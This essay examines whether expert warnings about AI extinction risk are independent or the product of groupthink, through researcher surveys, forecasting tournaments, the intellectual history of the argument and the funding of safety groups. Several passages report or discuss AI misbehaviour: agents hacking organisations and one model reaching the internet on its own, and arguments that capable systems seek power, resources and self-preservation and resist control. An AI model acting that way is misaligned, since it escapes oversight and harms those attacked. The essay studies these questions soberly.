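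### The employees missing from the series

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier labs employ 10,000 people and that one in 2,000 would resign with a public warning even if the danger were imaginary. There would then be about five such resignations even if AI were safe. If one in 200 would resign over a real danger, there would be about fifty, so a total of five would be reassuring. Nobody knows the true rates, and the true total is higher than five because other researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with similar warnings.

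The resignations also influenced one another. Benton had meant to explain his departure later but wrote sooner because of Coxon. Publicity was uneven too. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about one million for Sharma's letter. People who leave because they find the fear of extinction silly have little reason to announce it, and few newspapers would report it if they did. Others leave for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI two days after Sharma left Anthropic, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

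Employees who stay and say nothing may be unworried, or they may be protecting their shares. Benton describes others who are frightened but believe that less conscientious people would replace them. Bengio challenged that reasoning when he urged safety-minded staff to leave. OpenAI's old exit agreements also silenced some former employees. An outsider can't tell these people apart. On September 10, Robinson was advertising for an editor to join his team at OpenAI, so anyone counting worried employees that day would probably have left him out.

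## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Surveys can show how common worry is among researchers, which a list of eminent scientists cannot, because they put the same question to a large part of a field, including people journalists would not think to quote. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys, and the group published the latest results in September 2026.

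Alexander relies on the 2024 round to argue that experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside. The respondents were 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. If they are typical, Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20 percent is an ordinary opinion among AI researchers.

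A mostly academic sample shows that many academics are worried, but Alexander's comparison also needs separate figures for academics and company employees, which he does not give. For the previous round, in 2023, Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ* that the median estimate (the middle answer) was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. This is only a partial answer, because the two medians could still differ a good deal.

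### Three wordings of one question

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The survey randomly assigned them one of three versions of the extinction question. The broadest version asked about "future AI advances", and the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

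Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question did not change the median. But respondents asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gave a median of 10 percent. They rated one route to disaster as more likely than a similar group rated all routes combined, which can't be right. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to picture. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or higher. The "more than half" figure from 2024 may therefore reflect growing worry, or little more than the wording of the question.

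Researchers are just as inconsistent about dates. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such framing effects are significant. It also notes that in 2022 researchers had expected the first milestone in 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 estimate.

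Yet the median answer to the broad extinction question was 5 percent in both years. Either researchers think the arrival date of such machines has little effect on the risk, or people write 5 percent when something seems unlikely but they don't want to rule it out.

Grace has considered a version of the second possibility. In one experiment, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent when answering on a percentage scale. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million and rounded to a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is fair, but it assumes people have a definite estimate to round. The experiment suggests that many don't, though the lightning example may have lowered answers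 as much as the percentage scale raises them.

### The researchers who didn't reply

About 15 percent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates their share, but there is a limit to how much. On the most alarming wording, about half the respondents gave 10 percent or more. They made up about 7.5 percent of everyone invited, so the true share of worried researchers can't be lower than that. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be a third. For it to be only 10 percent, three in four of the worried researchers would have had to reply and only one in twelve of the rest.

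Such a large difference seems unlikely, because the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The known imbalances in the sample also don't all bias the results in the same direction. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them might have raised the overall estimates.

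Grace's best check was to look at respondents who had previously given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent. These respondents are unlikely to have answered out of zeal or to have learned their estimate on LessWrong.

The same check makes the respondents less impressive as experts. Someone who has hardly thought about superintelligence gives a first impression, perhaps from the news, even if they are skilled at training neural networks. Grace says that those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which makes the results slightly more credible. But the survey is better evidence that the worry is widespread than that it is well founded. The large sample doesn't change this, because the respondents' errors may be correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, the 1,580 people in the 2024 round would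 count as only about five independent judges.

The 2024 round also leaves more room for bias. Grace mentions tens of thousands who did not respond, so probably fewer than one in ten took part. Self-selection can greatly raise the average estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent when asked nearly the same question beforehand, three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

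### Objections to asking about extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich said that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

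This is a good objection to the questions that contain the assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question don't, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer 0. Dietterich's stronger complaint is that few respondents do anything like a careful risk analysis and that the survey doesn't ask them to justify their answers. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are rough guesses. She values them because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and a survey can refute that even if every estimate is poor.

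Dietterich's refusal is a small piece of evidence that skeptics decline to take part too. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined why they did so. Only twelve answered, and two of them said they did not want to help campaigns to slow AI or draw attention away from other problems.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace admits that because the question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5 or 10 percent is for extinction. Some respondents described other disasters in their comments. Newspapers that reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what researchers had said.

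AI Impacts also has close ties to the people accused of groupthink. It has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and in 2022 Grace sent some invitations under MIRI's logo, though the logos made no clear difference to how many people replied. Asked about the connection, Grace told Scientific American, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something", and pointed out that she had written a detailed case against expecting extinction. These ties don't give thousands of respondents a reason to skew their answers, but they could easily influence which questions AI Impacts asks, so surveys written by researchers with different sympathies are a useful comparison.

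### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability. They think the wording of the AI Impacts survey makes its findings less valuable, because it treats researchers as fortune-tellers and hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

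A researcher read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and lost jobs (7.1 percent).

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because the two questions measure different things. Someone in San Francisco can think a terrible earthquake is quite likely and still worry most about the rent. Similarly, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still answer "fake news" when asked what worries them most. So the 3.4 percent is not the share of researchers who think AI could end humanity, and headlines that present it that way are as misleading as those about a 5 percent chance of doom.

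The UCL result is still a problem for anyone who relies heavily on the AI Impacts surveys. If half of all researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, only about one in fifteen of that half put it first when they could choose any answer. Someone who takes a one in ten chance of losing everything seriously ought to rank it above misinformation. Some may think the danger is decades away, and others may be avoiding the thought, as Bengio says he did. But many researchers probably give a figure of 10 percent when surveyed and seldom think about it otherwise.

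The total also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 percent named alignment and control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, disempowerment or safety in general. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent. The team does combine its categories for people misusing AI, which reach nearly 25 percent. Even at 12 percent, worry about AI getting out of control is about half as common as worry about people misusing it.

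Researchers' expectations about the technology explain some of the difference, because people who think human-level AI will never exist rarely worry about losing control of it. Among researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think so.

Some researchers who are optimistic about AI overall still give high estimates of its risk. In the UCL survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

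The UCL survey had a weaker sample than the AI Impacts survey of 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people in their analysis are about 4 percent of those invited. The British government's research funder paid for the survey, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so effective altruists did not fund it. The UCL team still had a point of view, and they describe their result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. They were always likely to get such a result by asking an open question about the single greatest worry.

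Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers could favor this because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many of them expect extinction.

### Company employees and academics

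Karanam, who sorted the answers to the UCL survey, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 percent of company employees and about 3 percent of academics named existential risk. Company researchers were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Neither result fits the idea that people warn about extinction because their employers profit from it, since company employees would then sound more worried than academics.

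*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) makes a more direct comparison on a much smaller scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

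| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People in industry were the most inclined in Field's survey to call the risks overstated. This makes it hard to argue that working for a business that sells AI generally makes people exaggerate the danger. But the charge of exaggerating out of self-interest is mostly aimed at executives at a few frontier labs, and Field's group includes engineers at any kind of company, so the result doesn't settle whether the charge is true of Altman or Amodei.

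The academics' responses are a problem for Alexander's argument. The academics have no AI company to promote, and on average they leaned slightly toward thinking the risks were overstated. The safety researchers were far more worried than either of the other groups. These figures are almost exactly what a critic would expect if they believed that alarm about AI was confined to one small community.

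But academics mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as did 77 percent of all respondents. The two answers are consistent if the academics were thinking of people like Yudkowsky when they called the risk overstated. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and keeps hearing that it is 95 percent can reasonably say the risk is both overstated and worth worrying about.

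All these averages come from very few people. There were probably just 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry, because each of the safety researchers' nine averages is a whole number of sevenths and each of the industry averages is a whole number of fourteenths. With groups that small, a gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap of 1.7 between safety researchers and academics is too large for that, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so their answers are poor evidence of what safety researchers elsewhere believe.

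Field suggests that many experts are skeptical because they don't know the arguments. 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power and stay in operation. A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

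The relationship is weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. And people can have the idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, while only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well.

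Field also tested whether reading the arguments changed people's opinions. Respondents read one of four short texts, including an extract from Russell and, as a control, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for skepticism, Russell's extract should have shifted opinions more, though a few minutes of reading might not change anyone's mind on a large subject.

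### Forecasters

People who build AI have no special training in predicting its effects, so some researchers have asked professional and serious amateur forecasters about its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert put it at 6 percent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

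The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Both groups had months to exchange arguments, but their medians still differed by a factor of about eight at the end.

The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and success on those is a poor guide to how well they can forecast to the end of the century. Among the experts in the tournament, 42 percent had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, which may be why the experts' estimates were higher. But people who already thought the risk was high would have been more likely to go to such meetups, so attendance alone doesn't establish whether the meetups changed anyone's mind.

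The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy selected by the organizers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel is less dominated by AI researchers than the other surveys. Of the 277 experts who answered in the late summer of 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy institutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of these professions. Those early forecasts were about AI's progress and use rather than extinction, but they are further evidence that working in the industry doesn't by itself push opinions in one direction.

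In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the medians are 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, and by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the medians are 1, 5 and 10 percent by the same years.

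The panel's estimates of 2 and 10 percent each assume a scenario that may not occur, so neither is its overall forecast. Treating the two scenarios as equally likely, and ignoring everything in between, would give about 6 percent.

The experts' disagreement resembles the one between MIRI and MacAskill. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

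Superforecasters doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they do expect smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the general public 35 percent. Superforecasters had been the least worried group in the 2022 tournament, but their high estimate here suggests that their doubts about extinction don't come from general complacency about AI.

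The catastrophe LEAP asked about would kill more than 800 million people but could leave most of humanity alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio held for the LEAP panel, its 10 percent estimate for rapid progress would correspond to about 2.5 percent for extinction. This conversion is rough, but it shows how much an estimate depends on which outcome a survey asks about.

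Some surveys use "catastrophic" much more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see how the others answered. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 85 percent or more. The experts can't have meant anything close to extinction, and their list includes fraud and loss of privacy. A Delphi panel is also a poor test of the groupthink charge, because seeing one another's answers encourages people to converge.

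### The safety community's own estimates

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, so this survey is about as close as anyone has come to polling the people accused of groupthink. The respondents are clearly more worried than AI researchers in general. None of them gave less than 5 percent, whereas at least half of the researchers who answered the broad AI Impacts question in 2023 gave 5 percent or less. One would expect this gap if people in the community talk each other into alarm, but also if people who conclude that the risk is high go to work on reducing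 it and those who conclude that it is low do something else.

The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. A community that enforced a single opinion would not produce such a wide range, though enforcement might still explain why no one answered below 5 percent. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization, which the question allowed because it didn't mention AI.

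### Which figures can be compared

| Survey | Sample | Outcome | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Same | None given | More than half gave at least 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
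| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| LEAP, May to June 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 10% if progress is rapid, 2% if slow |

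The tournament gives the cleanest comparisons because its experts and superforecasters answered identical questions in the same months. In 2022 its AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12 percent without assuming rapid progress in AI, while LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even when they did assume it. AI advanced strikingly in the four years between the two surveys, so the lower figure can't be due to slower technology. The most likely reason is that LEAP surveyed a broader range of people, which suggests that the choice of experts had raised the tournament's estimate.

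The two AI Impacts rounds are comparable, apart from the effects of wording. The summit's figures are only loosely comparable with them, because its question set a deadline, which should lower the answers, and covered every cause, which should raise them. Still, those differences do not easily explain the gap between a median of 25 percent and one of 5 to 10 percent.

The AI Impacts and LEAP figures can't be compared directly because they cover different outcomes. AI Impacts would count an AI that took permanent control without killing anybody, but LEAP wouldn't. Only LEAP would count a disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors in control. LEAP's 10 percent therefore doesn't confirm the 10 percent that many researchers gave AI Impacts, or Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for the end of humanity.

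## Shared reading, personal contact and funding

The people best known for warning about extinction have read many of the same books, signed the same letters and, in some cases, taken money from the same donors. Each link makes it more likely that if one of them is wrong, the others are wrong in the same way. Old lectures, textbooks, grant records and lists of signatures show when many of these links began and what each person believed beforehand.

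### Warnings older than the rationalists

In a 1951 lecture, about half a century before MIRI was founded, Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing pointed to an earlier source for the idea, *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve and come to rule people.

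Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the danger in more detail. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener warned that a more capable learning machine might act too fast for anyone to stop it, and might carry out its instructions at the expense of what people wanted. A machine running a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsold bottles, and one that learned strategy from war games might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Wiener advised checking, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is one "which we really desire".

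Russell quotes this advice in *Human Compatible* and makes the same point with the story of King Midas. Wiener also anticipated the worry about control. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters, and concluded that a machine can't be both completely subservient and completely intelligent.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, writers who quote Good often leave out this condition. They also leave out the opening sentence of his paper, where he claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and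 wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction".

These dates show that warnings about the danger predate the rationalists. But Turing, Wiener and Good aren't three independent sources. Good had worked as a statistician on Turing's wartime codebreaking team, Wiener had discussed cybernetics with Turing in 1947, and Wiener also cited Butler. None of the three estimated how likely a catastrophe was.

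They are also a hand-picked group, because Muehlhauser compiled his timeline while running the institute that became MIRI and was looking for people who had anticipated its views. There were early skeptics too. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* within months. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's.

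### How Russell's textbook changed

Samuel's view was close to the one Russell and Norvig took in the 2003 second edition of their textbook. They listed the end of the human race among the possible consequences of AI, but thought that robots designed to adopt their owners' goals would probably serve people rather than conquer them.

Russell and Norvig express more worry in the third edition, dated 2010. A LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, reproduces some of the relevant passages, and the person who posted them was delighted by "such mainstream coverage". Russell and Norvig cite Omohundro's 2008 argument that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. They also mention a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program meant to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build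 itself bigger computers. They conclude that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess. They refer readers to Yudkowsky for more on designing a "friendly" AI.

By the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 2020, Russell and Norvig had moved the problem of giving machines the wrong objective into the opening chapter. They cited Wiener's warning there and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* elsewhere in the book.

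This history supports the groupthink charge more than Russell's early public warning does. Between 2003 and 2010 the textbook went from mild reassurance to concern, for which it cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, among others. Omohundro is less of an outsider than he looks, because he spoke at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2007. Norvig spoke there that year too, and readers can't tell whether he or Russell wrote the textbook's new passages. The rationalists and their associates therefore probably had some influence on the book, and perhaps on Russell, several years before he warned the public.

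A citation shows that an author read something and thought it worth mentioning, but it doesn't show whether the author tested it. Russell's later work on the off-switch problem, in which he proposed his own solution and then helped to publish its limitations, is better evidence on that.

### Borrowed conclusions and borrowed arguments

By Goldman's test, people who believe that AI might kill everyone add much evidence only if they have checked the argument, even a borrowed one, instead of accepting the conclusion on someone else's authority.

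Bengio could have adopted the conclusion earlier from his student Krueger or from the draft of Russell's book that he read in 2019. In his October 2026 letter, he recalls telling himself that if the risks were real, they were remote and other people would fix them in time. He changed his mind more than three years after reading the draft, when ChatGPT changed his view of how soon the danger might arrive, so he was not simply following Russell.

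Bengio checked one part of the argument, the timing, against his own research. It is less clear how thoroughly he checked the claim that a capable machine would resist control. He accepted that claim after reading it in other people's work, and has since developed it with co-authors, including Michael Cohen, who came from Russell's center at Berkeley. This later work is real research, but a researcher who sets out to develop an argument isn't well placed to notice if it is wrong.

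Hinton had also met the argument long before 2023. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes the two men talking at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, but he told the reporter that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. In 2023, like Bengio, he mostly changed his mind about when such AI would arrive, not about whether people could control a superintelligence.

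He also has close contacts inside the industry. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students with whom he founded DNNresearch, later co-founded OpenAI. Hinton told Bartlett in 2025 that they still had lunch when Sutskever visited Toronto, though Sutskever didn't tell him what had gone on at the company. These conversations could easily have influenced Hinton's sense of the danger, and he openly adjusts his public estimate toward the opinions of people he knows. But Sutskever can't have given him the argument about copying weights, which comes from Hinton's own specialty.

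The more recent agreement between Bengio, Hinton and Russell is much weaker evidence. In May 2024 *Science* published a paper on extreme AI risks that the three co-wrote with others, with Bengio as first author. People who write papers together end up using the same arguments, so older documents, such as Russell's 2014 article, are the most useful for judging their independence. In March 2023, more than a month before Hinton left Google, Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he wasn't just following Hinton's announcement.

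### Yann LeCun as a comparison

Yann LeCun has much the same background as Hinton and Bengio. He was Hinton's postdoctoral researcher, worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s, and co-wrote a 2015 review of deep learning with both of them. Yet he does not share their worry about AI, which suggests that training and friendship are not enough to explain it.

In October 2019, Russell and LeCun debated the arguments for AI risk on Facebook, and Bengio joined in to ask LeCun for his response to Russell. Russell used his example of the coffee-fetching robot, and LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without any safeguards or any way to correct it.

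LeCun's dissent is good evidence that the three prizewinners' errors are far from perfectly correlated. But it also suggests one reason the other two agree. LeCun thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, so their progress didn't alarm him. It did alarm Hinton and Bengio, within about a year of each other. If PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 made superintelligence look closer than it was, both men made the same error for the same reason.

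Someone who suspects Hinton and Bengio of following each other could also suspect LeCun of following his employer. He worked for Meta (then Facebook) from 2013 until the end of 2025, and a Meta executive had good reason to call AI safe. He has continued to say he isn't worried since leaving, which suggests that the job alone doesn't explain his opinion. But he left to run his own AI company, so he has had a stake in the industry since 2013, whereas Hinton has been out of it since 2023, apart from any shares he kept.

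LeCun's answer to Russell relies heavily on designers being competent, and recent events count against that assumption. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists incidents disclosed by four companies. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models hacked three organizations during testing, a Meta model got onto the internet by itself and hacked another company, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a cybersecurity test. The companies failed to contain capable systems, but the incidents don't show that any of the systems had a drive to survive.

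### Who pays for safety work

The groupthink charge is about money as well as ideas, because a donor can keep a community together. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, publishes its grants. A reader can compare the grant dates with the recipients' earlier statements to see whether they were already worried about AI before they were funded.

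| Date | Donor and amount | Recipient | Position before the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, $5.6 million | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Russell had warned publicly in 2014 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, $500,000, rising to more than $14.7 million by July 2022 | MIRI | Yudkowsky had been worried since 2003 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, $2.4 million over four years | Bengio's institute Mila and McGill University | Bengio was not yet convinced |
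| 2021 | Open Philanthropy, $11.4 million over five years | Russell's center | As above |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, $5.2 million | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco | Its founders had set it up to reduce the risk |
| June 2025 | Several donors, $30 million | LawZero | Bengio had warned publicly in 2023 |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany, up to C$300 million | LawZero | As above |

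Russell, Yudkowsky and Bengio all became worried before they received the large sums that now support their work, so the money didn't cause their worry. The 2017 grant is even stronger evidence of this. Open Philanthropy gave it for research on AI safety, but two years later Bengio was still dismissing the fear of extinction, and it was something other than the grant that eventually changed his mind.

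LawZero has a wide range of donors, some of whom made their fortunes in the industry Bengio criticizes. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, names as donors Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology. *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches $30M Nonprofit LawZero for Safer AI Systems* adds Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and charities connected with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Gates Foundation, whose wealth comes from Microsoft, also gave a grant in August 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

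Some of these donors have also funded the labs. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports that Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. So a donor may profit from a lab while paying people who want to restrain it. MIRI still wants to outlaw the labs' next models and Bengio is trying to recruit their staff, which counts against any suggestion that the donations keep the labs' opponents friendly.

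In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, whose chief executive puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support any project that will need a lot of chips, so the donation is little evidence of how the company views the danger.

### What the governments bought

In February 2026 the Canadian and German governments named LawZero's kind of research as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Bengio had said that LawZero's first $30 million would last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or until about the end of 2026. The Logic reported that when the Canadian government first promised support, LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted. On September 16 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up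 to" C$300 million, somewhat more than US$200 million.

If the governments pay the full amount, they will have provided about 85 percent of all the cash LawZero has raised. This greatly reduces its dependence on effective altruists but brings in donors with their own aims. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on building "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero will open an office in Berlin and buy computing power from Canadian data center companies. A minister who thought extinction very unlikely could still want all of that, so the size of the commitment doesn't measure how worried the two governments are.

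### Whether the money is now a reason to stay worried

Funding can make a belief harder to give up, even if the belief came before the money. Karpf's complaint about ideologues with almost unlimited resources is partly about this. It can happen even if nobody is greedy. Donors who fear extinction look for researchers who fear it too. Those researchers hire staff, train students and hold conferences, while people who decide the danger is small move to other work or never apply for a grant. After ten years, the field consists mostly of worried people, even though the donors never paid anyone to change their mind.

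The first of the recipients' two answers is that they chose a structure that protects them. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that it will be "insulated from market and government pressures", and Bengio writes that groups like his "answer to no shareholders". That is true, but insulation from governments is harder when they supply most of the budget.

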